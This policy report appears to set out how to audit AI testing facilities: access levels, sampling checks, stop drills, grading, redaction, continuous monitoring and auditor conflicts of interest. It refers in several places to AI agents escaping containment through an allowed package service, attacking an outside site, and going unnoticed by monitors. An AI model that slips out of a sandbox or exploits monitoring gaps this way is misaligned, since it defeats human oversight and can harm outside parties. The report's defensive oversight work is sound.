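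Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access to a model, based on how much an outside evaluator can learn about it and how deeply they can examine it. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send queries and read the output. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal calculations, and white-box access adds all of them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines the terms differently. Its grey-box access includes the logs, prompts, configuration and records of an agent's actions, but not the model's weights or training data. That is close to what a facility auditor needs. An operator that had promised "grey-box access" could in good faith provide some of the model's internal calculations and withhold the network logs, so the access agreement should list the specific records and systems.

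The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face incident, METR listed what independent investigators would need, including complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved and a way to search the training data. An annual facility audit needs the transcripts, environments and interviews, but it can usually do without the training data because it isn't meant to explain why a model misbehaved.

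Auditors also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most model evaluations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ten working days on site may be enough at Harbour, since the auditors don't have to find out what a model can do.

### Reading documents and interviewing staff

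METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what outsiders can obtain from a willing company. In one review, METR used non-public evidence from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also mentions answers to more than two dozen questions about one report, and five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. Existing documents are often the most useful evidence because nobody wrote them for the reviewer.

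Harbour's auditors start with the network plan, prompts, alerts, incident log and duty rota, and look mainly for inconsistencies between them. For example, the monitoring system shows 31 alerts in March, but staff have written explanations for only 29. An engineer says he closed the other two as false alarms. The auditors read the transcripts of both runs and agree that the alerts were false alarms.

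The auditors choose whom to interview, speak to each person alone and ask several people the same questions. If an auditor had asked several teams at OpenAI about the strangest thing an agent had done that spring, the answers might have revealed the gap between what one team knew in May and what the leaders understood.

At Harbour, the auditors ask three people on the duty rota who may stop a run. Two say they can, but a new recruit on the night shift says she would probably phone her manager first. The written procedure allows her to stop any run herself, so the auditors plan the stop drill for one of her shifts.

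### How many configurations to check

The auditors could inspect some of the 200 configurations by hand. How many they need to inspect depends on how many are faulty, which they don't know, so they have to choose a fault rate they want to be fairly sure of detecting.

Suppose that a share *p* of a very large set of configurations is faulty. A configuration picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*. Removing one from a very large set hardly changes the share, so *n* random picks are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one fault, this has to be no more than 5%:

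(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

If 5% are faulty, the formula gives 58.4, so the auditors need 59 checks. If 1% are faulty, it gives 298.1, and they need 299.

In a small set, each sound configuration that the auditors remove makes the next pick more likely to be faulty. With *N* configurations, of which *D* are faulty, the chance that all *n* picks are sound is:

(*N* − *D*)/*N* × (*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *D* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

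If 10 of 200 configurations are faulty, the chance of missing all 10 is 5.2% after 50 checks and 4.9% after 51, so 51 checks are enough to bring it to 5% or less. If only one is faulty, the chance of missing it after *n* checks is (200 − *n*)/200, so the auditors need 190 checks.

| Configurations | Faulty | Random checks for a 95% chance of meeting a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Very large set | 5% | 59 |
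| Very large set | 1% | 299 |
| 200 | 10 | 51 |
| 200 | 1 | 190 |

The calculation assumes that the auditors draw at random from a complete list and recognise every fault they meet. If they recognise only 80% of faults, *p* falls from 5% to 4% in the first formula, and the number of checks needed rises from 59 to 74. If the list omits the overflow range, the result does not apply to that range.

A clean sample also doesn't rule out a few faulty configurations, and an agent needs only one open connection. If Harbour's auditors check 51 configurations and find no faults, it is unlikely that ten or more are faulty. But if five were faulty, the sample would still come back clean 23% of the time.

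The auditors should use software to check every configuration for any fault that could by itself let an agent reach an outside system. This applies to network connections, credentials and statements about internet access in the prompts. If one of 200 configurations has an open connection, checking 190 by hand leaves a 5% chance of missing it, while a script can try to contact an outside address from all 200. Sampling is good enough for training records and explanations of old alerts, where a few errors are tolerable and a person has to judge each case.

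Searching old transcripts for incidents has to be automated for the same reason. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July had problems. Someone reading those transcripts at random would have needed to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the six.

An automated check can miss problems, as Anthropic found when its automated search missed the fourth incident. Harbour's auditors compare the script's list of machines with the cloud provider's bill, then open a connection on a spare machine to check that the script reports it. They also check 51 configurations by hand for faults the script cannot detect.

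All 51 are sound. The script finds one open connection, in configuration 173 on the overflow range, which can reach the public internet through an old package service.

### The live test and the stop drill

An auditor picks a test from the day's schedule an hour before it starts. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, tries to test them as close to their deployment configuration as possible. A facility auditor similarly needs to see the set-up that customers get. The auditor checks the prompt against the live machine, then runs a harmless script inside the container to try to reach several forbidden addresses. Every attempt fails, and the monitor records each one.

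The stop drill interrupts real work, so Harbour and the auditors have agreed that it may ruin one customer's run. Only one senior manager knows the date, and he can cancel the drill in a real emergency. At 2.40 a.m. the auditors' script contacts a decoy server. The recruit acknowledges the alert in 6 minutes, against a limit of 15, and decides to stop all runs without phoning anyone. All processes and outside connections are shut down 7 minutes after her decision, within the limit of 10.

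She may have done well because the interview had made her more alert. The auditors repeat the drill two nights later with a colleague they haven't interviewed, and he passes too. They also shut down the monitor, and all runs stop within the permitted 5 minutes.

### Grading the findings

The auditors need fixed grades so that an operator can't bargain over the result. The following four would fit the certificate's rule that a facility must pass on its boundary, monitoring and ability to stop a test:

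| Grade | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The facility fails a criterion for its boundary, monitoring or ability to stop a test | Affected tests stop at once; no certificate until the auditors have retested |
| Major | It fails another criterion in a way that could help an agent do harm or make results unreliable | A conditional certificate at best, with a temporary safeguard and a deadline for the repair |
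| Minor | An isolated failure with little effect | The operator corrects it by a deadline |
| Observation | The facility passes, but the auditors expect trouble later | None |

At Harbour they record three findings:

| Finding | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration 173 has an unlisted internet connection | The script's output, which an auditor reproduced by hand | Critical |
| Credentials keep working for up to 24 hours after a run, because the system cancels them once a night | Successful logins with the credentials of 12 finished runs; the limit is one hour | Major |
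| One of 14 people on the duty rota has no training record | Personnel files; she completed the stop procedure without help | Minor |

Harbour argues that the second finding should be graded minor because leftover credentials are harmless inside a closed network. The auditors keep the grade because the network was not closed. An agent on configuration 173 might have used the two faults together.

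The auditors also have to distinguish a false claim from one that the operator has not supported. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought that the report contained too little evidence to establish it. A reviewer can publish an opinion like that, but a facility auditor in the same position should mark the criterion as failed, because customers will take the certificate to mean that someone has seen the evidence.

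### Correcting errors and deciding

The auditors send Harbour their draft findings and give it five working days to point out factual errors. Harbour may also comment on the grades, but the auditors decide them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a structured stage like this, with the company's responses on record so that readers can see what it disputed and how the auditors replied.

A good record matters because drafts can change a lot. When Anthropic shared drafts of a risk report in 2025, both the report and the outside review went through several revisions (METR, 2025). Revision can improve a review, but a reader who sees only the last version can't tell whether the reviewer corrected a mistake or gave in to pressure. For a later review, METR (2026) published two versions with an appendix on the differences between them. Facility auditors could give the approving authority a similar list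 of changes.

Harbour stops using configuration 173 on the day the auditors report it. Closing the connection takes minutes, but the auditors also ask how it came about and whether any agent used it. It came from an old template that an engineer had copied in February. The gateway's logs show 212 runs on the configuration since then, none of which contacted an outsider. If one had, Harbour would have had to report an incident. Harbour deletes the template and starts running the connection script before every test. The auditors then rescan all 200 configurations and find no problems.

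Someone at the audit firm who took no part in the work then reads the file and decides whether to certify the facility. Harbour receives a certificate with this condition: "Within 30 days, the operator must ensure that every credential stops working within one hour of the end of its run. Until then, staff must cancel credentials by hand and record the time." Harbour has the same 30 days to train the recruit and complete her record.

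Refusing a certificate after a proper repair would encourage operators to hide faults from their auditors. A customer might still object to certifying a facility that had an open connection the month before, and the objection has some force because Harbour did not find the fault itself. The annex to the certificate should list the fault and the date it was corrected, so that customers can judge for themselves.

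### The report and its redactions

The full report describes the audit's scope, methods and sample, the limits on access, the findings and the operator's replies. The lead auditor signs it. Under the FRONTIER bill, the person who signs an IVO's report would certify that it is accurate and omits nothing material.

The bill would send the IVO's report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the final version before officials saw it. The annual compliance report would go to the developer, which would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill is unclear about which version officials would see. One clause requires the developer to send the department an unredacted copy of anything it redacts, while another lets officials request only the redacted report. A law on facilities should require that the full report go to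 the approving authority.

Public versions need some redaction, because a report on Harbour could help a thief work out where to look. The bill would permit redactions to an IVO's report only as far as reasonably necessary to protect things like trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and the public version would have to describe and justify them. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as overbroad. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to rule and could read the unredacted report. According to DLA Piper, the Illinois law instead lets developers use their discretion to decide which redactions are necessary, and requires them to explain those redactions only as far as the reasons for secrecy permit.

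The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for as much transparency as possible by default, so that others can judge an evaluation's limits and repeat it where feasible. According to UK AISI, it also allows for "selective disclosure", or withholding details that could help someone misuse a model. The public report on Harbour should include the scope, the access limits, the sample sizes and the grade of every finding. It can leave out network addresses, gateway rules and instructions for exploiting any fault that Harbour hasn't yet repaired.

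Readers can't judge whether a blacked-out paragraph matters, so they need the auditors to tell them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face incident, opens by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Every public audit report should include a similar statement or warn that the auditors can't make one.

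### What a bad audit looks like in the file

An official who has never visited the site can often spot a poor audit from the auditors' working papers. If Harbour's auditors had accepted the first scope it proposed, their certificate would have covered only 160 of the 200 configurations on the cloud bill, leaving out the one with the open connection. An official could have found the gap by comparing the certificate with the bill, since both would have been in the file.

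The dates an audit covers can limit its scope as much as the places it covers. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face report. Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title by one of the three, gives 7 to 13 July as the period that OpenAI defined as in scope. The version on Redwood Research's website starts at 26 June. Both periods leave out the first signs of trouble, which appeared in May. This limit was reasonable for a short investigation of an attack in July, and the dates are public, but in an annual audit the same limit would have hidden those signs.

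When the operator has chosen the evidence, the audit file typically contains an email with 51 configurations attached and no record of how they were chosen. The sampling calculations are then invalid, because the operator may have sent the best 51. A sound file contains the complete list of configurations, dated before the draw, and the starting number for the random draw, so that anyone can repeat it.

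Preparation for an audit shows up in a facility's change records. An official might see that staff edited 34 configurations in the week before the auditors arrived, compared with about five in a normal week, and that the facility ran half the usual number of tests during the visit. Some preparation is welcome, because one purpose of an audit is to get operators to tidy up. The auditors still have to find out how the facility operated during the rest of the year. They can do this by picking past dates at random and examining the saved settings and logs from those days.

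Auditors who accept documents in place of tests write entries like "Network Policy 4.2" in the evidence column instead of a machine's name, a time and a result. This mistake is easy to make when an operator's paperwork is excellent. An auditor who had relied on the prompts at Irregular would have passed machines with a live internet connection. The authority could reject any file that cites only a document for a criterion that requires a test.

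## Keeping a certificate valid between annual audits

An annual certificate describes a facility as the auditors found it. If an engineer connects the facility to the internet a week after the audit, it might be a year before anyone from outside checks for the connection. Operators can reduce this risk by running automatic checks between audits and reporting major changes and incidents. The approving authority also needs the power to narrow or suspend a certificate before it expires.

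### How long a fault lasts

Suppose faults arise at random times and only audits find them. If audits are *T* months apart and a fault arises *t* months after one, it lasts *T* − *t* months. Since *t* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T*, the average fault lasts *T*/2 months, which is six months under annual audits and about six weeks under quarterly ones.

Auditors also miss some faults. If each audit has a probability *q* of finding a given fault, the fault outlasts (1 − *q*)/*q* audits on average, and its expected duration is:

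*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *q*)/*q*

If each audit has an 80% chance of finding a fault (*q* = 80%), the fault would last nine months on average under annual audits and about ten weeks under quarterly ones. A daily script with the same success rate would find it in 18 hours on average. These figures assume that each check is independent of the others, which is too optimistic for a script, because one that misses a fault today will probably miss it tomorrow.

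In 2026, several new AI models could be released within six months. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic launched its own new model 19 days later, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). A contractor that worked for both companies could test several new models on the same faulty machine before anyone discovered the fault. If the fault left a connection open, a new model may be the first one capable of finding and using it.

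Quarterly audits would help, but a full audit takes two or three months, so auditors would be at the facility almost constantly. The US government's programme for checking cloud services has a less burdensome arrangement.

### How FedRAMP combines annual and continuous checks

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies the security of cloud services that US agencies use. Under its older rules, providers must share scans for software flaws and lists of unfixed weaknesses at least monthly. They must also share the outside assessor's scans at least yearly.

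FedRAMP published a redesign in June 2026. Its *What's Changing in 2026* says most people involved had come to treat "continuous monitoring" as another name for vulnerability scans. Under the new rules, the work is called "ongoing certification" and covers much more than scans, and providers that don't do it lose their certification. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) gives the start date as 4 July 2026 for new certifications under 20x, the programme's preferred track, and 1 January 2027 for existing ones.

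Under FedRAMP, an outside assessor still examines each service every year, except in a new transitional class. Between these assessments, providers check their own services. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires 20x providers in the class formerly called "Moderate" to check their machines at least every three days, and everything that isn't a machine at least every three months. Providers must also treat a failure of their monitoring, or an out-of-date description of a control, as a weakness to fix. Under FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026), they also send their customers a report every three months on changes, planned changes and incidents.

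The most useful rule for AI testing facilities is the one on evidence in FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026). A provider that relies on a firewall must show that the blocking rules are in place and that they actually block traffic. Assessors must examine the controls themselves, not just documents or screenshots. It is too early to know whether FedRAMP's redesign works, since most providers don't have to follow all of it until 2027.

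At a testing facility, a daily script could try to reach a forbidden address from every listed machine, try to log in with expired credentials, and plant a harmless event to see whether an alert appears. The results would show whether those controls worked on those machines at that moment, but not whether the list of machines was complete. A script working from the scope Harbour Evaluations first proposed would have missed its overflow range and reported no problems.

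Traffic figures can also mislead. OpenAI's agents got out through a package service they were allowed to use, so the number of blocked connections could have looked normal throughout. A script also can't judge whether people respond sensibly to an alert. An automatic record of the alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed on 27 June would probably have shown it as properly handled.

The operator also produces this evidence itself and could leave out bad results. An auditor could test for this by arranging with one senior manager to open a connection on a spare machine, then checking whether the connection appears in the operator's next report.

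### Changes and incidents that need a new check

Many faults come from changes, as when an engineer at Harbour copied an old template, so it makes sense to check after a change instead of waiting for a fixed date. A change is material if it could cause the facility to fail one of the criteria or take its tests outside the certificate's scope. Adding an address to the allowlist is material if the certificate covers only the old list, but replacing a crashed machine with an identical one isn't.

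FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes into three kinds. Providers don't have to report routine changes. They must report "adaptive" changes within 10 business days of finishing them. They must report "transformative" changes 30 business days before starting, again 10 business days before, and again afterwards. An AI authority could copy this structure but would need different examples. FedRAMP counts updating firewall rules as routine and adding a model to an approved AI service as adaptive. That is reasonable when the aim is to protect customers' data, but at a testing facility either change could let an agent escape.

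The table proposes five events that should trigger a new check.

| Event | Who notifies whom | Deadline | New check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed network boundary | Operator tells the auditor and the authority | 10 business days before; in an emergency, one business day after | Connection tests on every affected machine |
| New contractor that controls machines, networks or monitoring | Operator tells the auditor, the authority and customers | 10 business days before the contractor starts | Who is responsible for what, and a stop drill |
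| Much more capable model | Developer tells the operator, which tells the auditor and the authority | 5 business days before the first run | Whether internet access, monitoring and staffing are still adequate |
| Serious incident | Operator tells affected outsiders, the authority, the auditor and customers | Outsiders within an hour if the agent may still be active; a written notice to everyone within 72 hours | The cause, and every configuration that shares it |
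| Change of ownership | Operator tells the authority, the auditor and customers | By the day of the transfer | Who can stop a test, and the new owner's ties to developers and the auditor |

A model should count as much more capable if its developer gives it a higher risk rating than any model the facility has tested, or if an early run shows it solving a hacking task that no earlier model has solved there. The notice period for models is short because contractors often deliver results within 72 hours, and a longer wait could lead developers to test less.

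The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER bill would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. FedRAMP's new deadlines for a first report range from 15 minutes to one business day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a notice sent after 72 hours could have arrived after it was over. The one-hour call in the table is meant for such cases. But every deadline starts only when the operator discovers the incident, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until a week after it ended.

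The bill would require large developers to update a disclosure statement by the date of any material change to it. If the company is privately held, the statement would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it.

A new check need only cover what has changed. There is a precedent in FedRAMP's rules for new applicants (2026), which let an assessor refresh an out-of-date first assessment by reviewing the changes since then, unless that assessment is more than nine months old.

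### The reporting clocks in the FRONTIER bill

Section 5 of the bill sets deadlines for licensed auditors (IVOs) and the very large developers they assess. A law on testing facilities could set similar deadlines.

| Step | From | To | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment report | IVO | Commerce Department and developer | At least every six months |
| Description of corrective actions | Developer | IVO | 14 days after receiving the report |
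| Opinion on whether the actions are adequate | IVO | Developer | 7 days after receiving the description |
| Post-assessment report, including the opinion | Developer | Commerce Department | 30 days after receiving the assessment report |
| Supplemental report | IVO | Commerce Department and developer | 7 days after deciding that an earlier finding, recommendation or developer's statement no longer holds |
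| Response to a supplemental report | Developer | IVO | 7 days after receiving it |
| Opinion on the response | IVO | Developer | 7 days after receiving the response |
| Response and opinion together | Developer | Commerce Department | 21 days after receiving the supplemental report |
| Ad hoc assessment | IVO, when the department requires one | Commerce Department and developer | The department may require one at any time; the bill sets no deadline for the report |
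| Referral of an imminent catastrophic risk | IVO | Secretary of Commerce | As soon as practicable, and within 72 hours of the IVO's determination |

The department could require an ad hoc assessment to reproduce earlier findings, to check whether the developer has made the recommended corrections, or to respond to a significant change in risk. Such changes include a critical safety incident or a substantial modification to the developer's "model, system, or operations". Rebuilding a test network would probably count as such a modification.

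The main weakness is that the seven days for a supplemental report begin when the IVO reaches its conclusion. Section 5 gives the IVO access to information on request but does not require the developer to tell it about a change, and incident reports go to the Commerce Department. An IVO that didn't know what to ask could therefore not learn of a major change until its next regular assessment. A facility law should require operators to notify the auditor of changes directly.

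If everyone used all the time allowed, the department would receive the developer's response 28 days after the IVO identified the problem. That delay may be acceptable for a weak policy but not for an open connection, so a facility law should also make the operator stop the affected tests at once.

After a referral, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict all or part of a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. Each order would have to state the criteria for lifting it. Certificate suspensions should also be able to cover part of a facility and should state what the operator has to do. Unlike these orders, they should not lapse automatically, because the facility may still be unsafe when the time limit expires.

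### Narrowing, suspending or withdrawing a certificate

When an auditor reports a change, incident or fault, the authority could apply this rule:

1. Leave the certificate in force if the facility still meets every criterion and its tests remain within the certificate's scope.
2. Narrow it if the problem affects only some tests, the operator has stopped them, and the remaining tests don't depend on the affected system.
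3. Suspend it if the operator can't separate the affected tests from the rest, or if nobody yet knows how far a failure of the boundary, monitoring or stop procedure extends.
4. Withdraw it if the operator has deliberately misled the auditor or the authority, has kept running suspended tests, or has not corrected the fault within 90 days.

The authority should be able to suspend a certificate on reasonable doubt, since a few idle days do much less harm than an escaped agent. Withdrawal can ruin a contractor, so it should require proof and a hearing. If an operator asks the authority to lift a suspension, the authority could have 14 days to decide, as the Secretary would for an emergency order under the FRONTIER bill. The authority also needs a public web page with the current status of every certificate, because a customer can't tell from an old copy that a certificate has been suspended.

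Suppose Harbour decides, five months after its audit, to move its overflow range, which holds 40 of its 200 configurations, to a cheaper cloud provider. This changes the network boundary and brings in a new contractor. Harbour gives everyone 10 business days' notice. The main range has its own gateway and monitor, so on the day of the move the authority narrows the certificate to the other 160 configurations. Harbour stops testing on the overflow range that same day.

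Two auditors spend three days checking the new set-up. Their script finds no open connections, and staff pass a stop drill, but records from 6 of the 40 configurations never reach the monitor. Harbour fixes the problem in four days. The auditors then plant an event on each of the 40 configurations and see 40 alerts. The authority restores the full scope. Harbour has lost a fifth of its configurations for about two weeks.

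If the two ranges had shared a gateway, the auditors could not have vouched for the main range either, and the authority would have suspended the whole certificate until the auditors had tested that range. It would also have suspended the certificate if Harbour had moved the range secretly and the auditors had found out from a cloud bill. If Harbour had sent the authority old scan results as evidence about the new range, the authority would have had grounds to withdraw the certificate. Operators that report changes promptly should do much better than those that hide them, because the authority will learn of most changes only from the operators.

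### The cost of frequent checks

Notices take little effort to send, but officials have to read them. Harbour's staff normally edit about five configurations a week, or 260 a year. If an authority supervised 50 similar facilities and required a notice of every edit, it would receive 13,000 a year. At 20 minutes each, reading them would take about 4,300 hours, more than two full-time officials could manage. Nearly all the notices would describe harmless changes, and the officials would soon start skimming. If each facility instead sent six notices a year about the five events in the table, the authority would receive 300. Officials could spend two hours on each, and the total would be only 600 hours.

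To limit this problem, FedRAMP discourages formal notices of routine changes and no longer requires reports of incidents that have only a "potential" to compromise data. It also asks providers to spread out their quarterly reports, because hundreds arriving in the same week would overwhelm the agencies that review them.

An operator that changes its allowlist every week would still send too many notices under the proposed rule. It could ask the auditors to certify its procedure for changing the list, including who approves an address and which tests staff run before using it. It would then have to report only departures from the procedure. But many small, properly approved changes can add up to an open network, so the operator should list them in a quarterly report and the auditors should test the combined result.

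Mid-year visits also take auditors away from annual audits. The three-day check at Harbour used six auditor-days, so two such checks a year at 50 facilities would need 600 auditor-days. An authority with few auditors should save visits for changes to the boundary, monitoring or stop procedure, and rely on documents and automatic tests for the rest. After the first year, it should also review what each kind of notice led to and stop asking for any kind that has never prompted a check.

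## Identifying conflicts of interest and deciding what to do about them

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that a reasonable outsider would expect to bias an auditor's judgement. An auditor can have one without having done anything wrong. Most people who know enough to audit an AI testing facility have worked for a developer or taken money from one, or hope to, so an authority that refused everyone with a tie could approve almost nobody. Existing laws are fairly clear about shareholdings and fees that depend on the result, but much vaguer about auditors who rely on one client for much of their income or used to work for that client.

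### Five threats to an auditor's judgement

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants publishes a code of ethics that sorts the pressures on an auditor into five types of threat. The examples here are invented.

| Threat | What it means | Example at an AI testing facility |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor stands to gain or lose from the result | A developer provides a third of the audit firm's income, and a failed certificate could end the contract |
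| Self-review | The auditor has to judge its own earlier work | An engineer who set up the network gateway last year now tests whether it blocks traffic |
| Advocacy | The auditor has promoted the client's position | The lead auditor told legislators that a developer's hacking tests were safely contained, and now has to certify them |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too trusting | An auditor accepts a former colleague's word that an alert was a false alarm |
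| Intimidation | Pressure, real or perceived, deters the auditor from being objective | A developer hints that it will stop giving the auditor early access to models if a finding stays "critical" |

If a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that an accountant's independence was compromised, the code requires the accountant to remove the cause, find a safeguard that reduces the threat to an acceptable level, or turn down the work. This applies whether or not the accountant feels biased. A typical safeguard is a review by someone outside the team.

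Intimidation is probably a bigger problem in AI than in accounting. An accountant who falls out with a client loses a fee, but an AI evaluator may also lose access to the models the rest of its research depends on.

### Ties that are common in AI testing

The most obvious conflict of interest arises when an auditor helped build what it is auditing. If Irregular audited the environments it builds, it would have to find its own mistakes. Desai describes a similar case, in which a firm helps design a developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. She points out that the White House accord does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts, so nothing in it would prevent this.

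Advice is harder to classify, because every useful audit report contains some. An auditor should be able to tell Harbour Evaluations that its credentials should expire within an hour. But if the auditor also writes the script that cancels them, it will be reviewing its own work in next year's audit. California's AB 1405 draws a similar line, requiring auditors to describe measures that would address each deficiency, where appropriate, but barring them from auditing a control that they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the client.

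Equity is a common conflict of interest because developers pay many of their staff partly in shares. A former employee may still hold them years later, and shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation. If an auditor holds $2 million of shares in a developer and a failed certificate would reduce their value by 1%, the auditor would lose $20,000 by reporting the fault. The company may also be able to penalise former employees who criticise it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements put former employees at risk of losing shares they had already earned if they did so. OpenAI apologised and said that it would not enforce those terms, but an authority should still ask to see an auditor's exit agreement.

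Evaluators also receive free access to models and computing credits. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for evaluating their models, but that companies have given it both. It therefore still depends on them to some extent. An authority can distinguish access that the audit requires, which the operator should have to provide, from access that helps the auditor's other research, which is a gift. A facility auditor rarely needs credits, so it could refuse them with little effect on its work.

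Irregular charges developers for its work, and in September 2025 it announced $80 million in funding from a group led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia also owns shares in OpenAI, one of Irregular's customers. An investor in both companies would lose money on both if Irregular uncovered a scandal at OpenAI, though this doesn't show that Sequoia influences any test. Non-profit evaluators can have the same problem if a major donor has invested in a developer.

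Joint research can also create a conflict of interest. In September 2025 Apollo Research, a London evaluator that started with philanthropic grants, published research with OpenAI on training models not to deceive their users. Collaboration like this produces knowledge that outsiders could not get, but an evaluator that has helped to develop a safety method is poorly placed to certify that the method works.

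Staff move both ways between auditors and developers, and those who hope to join a developer are harder to identify than those who have left one, because only past jobs appear on a CV. A junior auditor who wants to work at a famous laboratory may assess it leniently without having spoken to anyone there.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months but is still employed by an outside organisation. The researchers from METR and Redwood Research who found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring during the three-week pilot were in roughly this position. Someone who stays that long can see how staff behave on an ordinary day, which auditors will often miss in a two-week audit.

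The same closeness creates a familiarity threat, and also a self-review threat if the evaluator helps to repair the faults. METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack that summer, and their knowledge of OpenAI was probably useful. But if an embedded researcher had redesigned an alert in July, and an investigator from the same organisation had to decide in August whether that alert worked, the investigator would have a reason to judge a colleague's work leniently.

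Evaluators embedded in a company should provide evidence to the auditor for the annual certificate, but should not decide whether to certify. Their own organisation should pay their salaries. The contract should fix the length of the placement, so that the company cannot end it early in response to bad news, and should protect the evaluators' right to publish. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes a proposal by Anthropic under which evaluators would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise be generally free to publish their concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review. This is a generous position for a company that would itself be under review, though a contract would still have to define what is confidential.

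### When disclosure is enough

The easiest response to a conflict is to disclose it, but experiments suggest that disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate and others when it was high. Those paid for high estimates suggested higher values, and they exaggerated even more when the estimators knew about the incentive. Estimators who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, and did worse than those who had not been told.

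The researchers suggest two reasons why disclosure may make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or they may feel freer to give biased advice once they have issued a warning. *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports a second set of experiments, in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when they could decide in private or when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure.

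None of these advisers were professional auditors who could lose their licences, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Discounting for bias is, if anything, harder with certificates. A reader can reduce a biased estimate of $20 to $16, but can't make a similar adjustment to the statement that no machine can reach the internet. A customer who learns that the auditor owned shares in the operator can only believe the statement or ignore it.

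Disclosure works better when it comes early enough for the recipient to act on it, for example by choosing another auditor or ordering a second check. Epoch AI, a research institute, built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with money from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems. Epoch made the funding public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its results on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians had written their problems without knowing about the funding, and Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open.

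Disclosure can be enough for small or distant ties, such as a junior auditor's internship at a developer four years ago. It can also be enough for larger ties if someone without the tie repeats the important checks. Disclosure and repeated checks are not enough when auditors own shares in the operator, receive a fee that depends on the result, or review their own work, because the incentive or blind spot is present during every judgement and a second reviewer sees only the judgements recorded in the file.

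### The wording of the laws

The text of SB 813 on GovBuddy allows an IVO to accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that make any payment, or its amount, depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a pass or a discount after a fail. But a developer could still promise the IVO a large consulting contract for the following year, and someone would have to prove that the contract was a reward for a good report.

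The rest of SB 813's conflict rules are criteria that the agency must consider when it decides whom to designate. One is having "no operational or management dependence" on the assessed company or its affiliates, which leaves out financial dependence. Another criterion covers "ensuring financial relationships do not impact the judgment and decisionmaking of the IVO", but an applicant could meet it by writing a good policy. The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must also consider conflicts that impair independence.

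The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER bill would bar a large frontier developer from hiring an annual auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other". This covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer and a developer that has invested in the auditor. The bill's definitions don't include "financial interest", but the term presumably excludes ordinary fees, since the next sentence allows the developer to pay for the auditor's services as long as no payment depends on the results. The bar applies to the audit firm, so if the lead auditor owns shares in the developer but the firm doesn't, the developer could argue that hiring the firm is allowed. The auditor's report would have to list any conflicts of the people who worked on the audit, so the shareholding would at least be disclosed.

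For licensed IVOs, the bill leaves most of the detail to the Commerce Department. The department would require IVOs to report their funding sources and how they earn revenue, and to audit their own staff and leaders. The person who signs an assessment would certify that the IVO has no conflicts of interest as the regulations define them. Subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict rules. The ban on results-based pay appears only in the clause on annual audits, so the department would need to repeat it for IVOs.

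In theory, the bill would also set a much stricter standard for IVOs. An applicant for a licence must have demonstrated "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", and its licence can be revoked if a change compromises this independence. Taken literally, this would exclude a firm that earns all its income from AI companies, even if ten of them each provided an equal share. The department would have to interpret the phrase more loosely, or it would have few applicants other than universities and large accounting firms.

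Illinois has its own bar on financial interests. Its Act also requires each audit report to describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts and any conflicts of the staff involved, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The FRONTIER bill would require almost the same disclosures from annual auditors.

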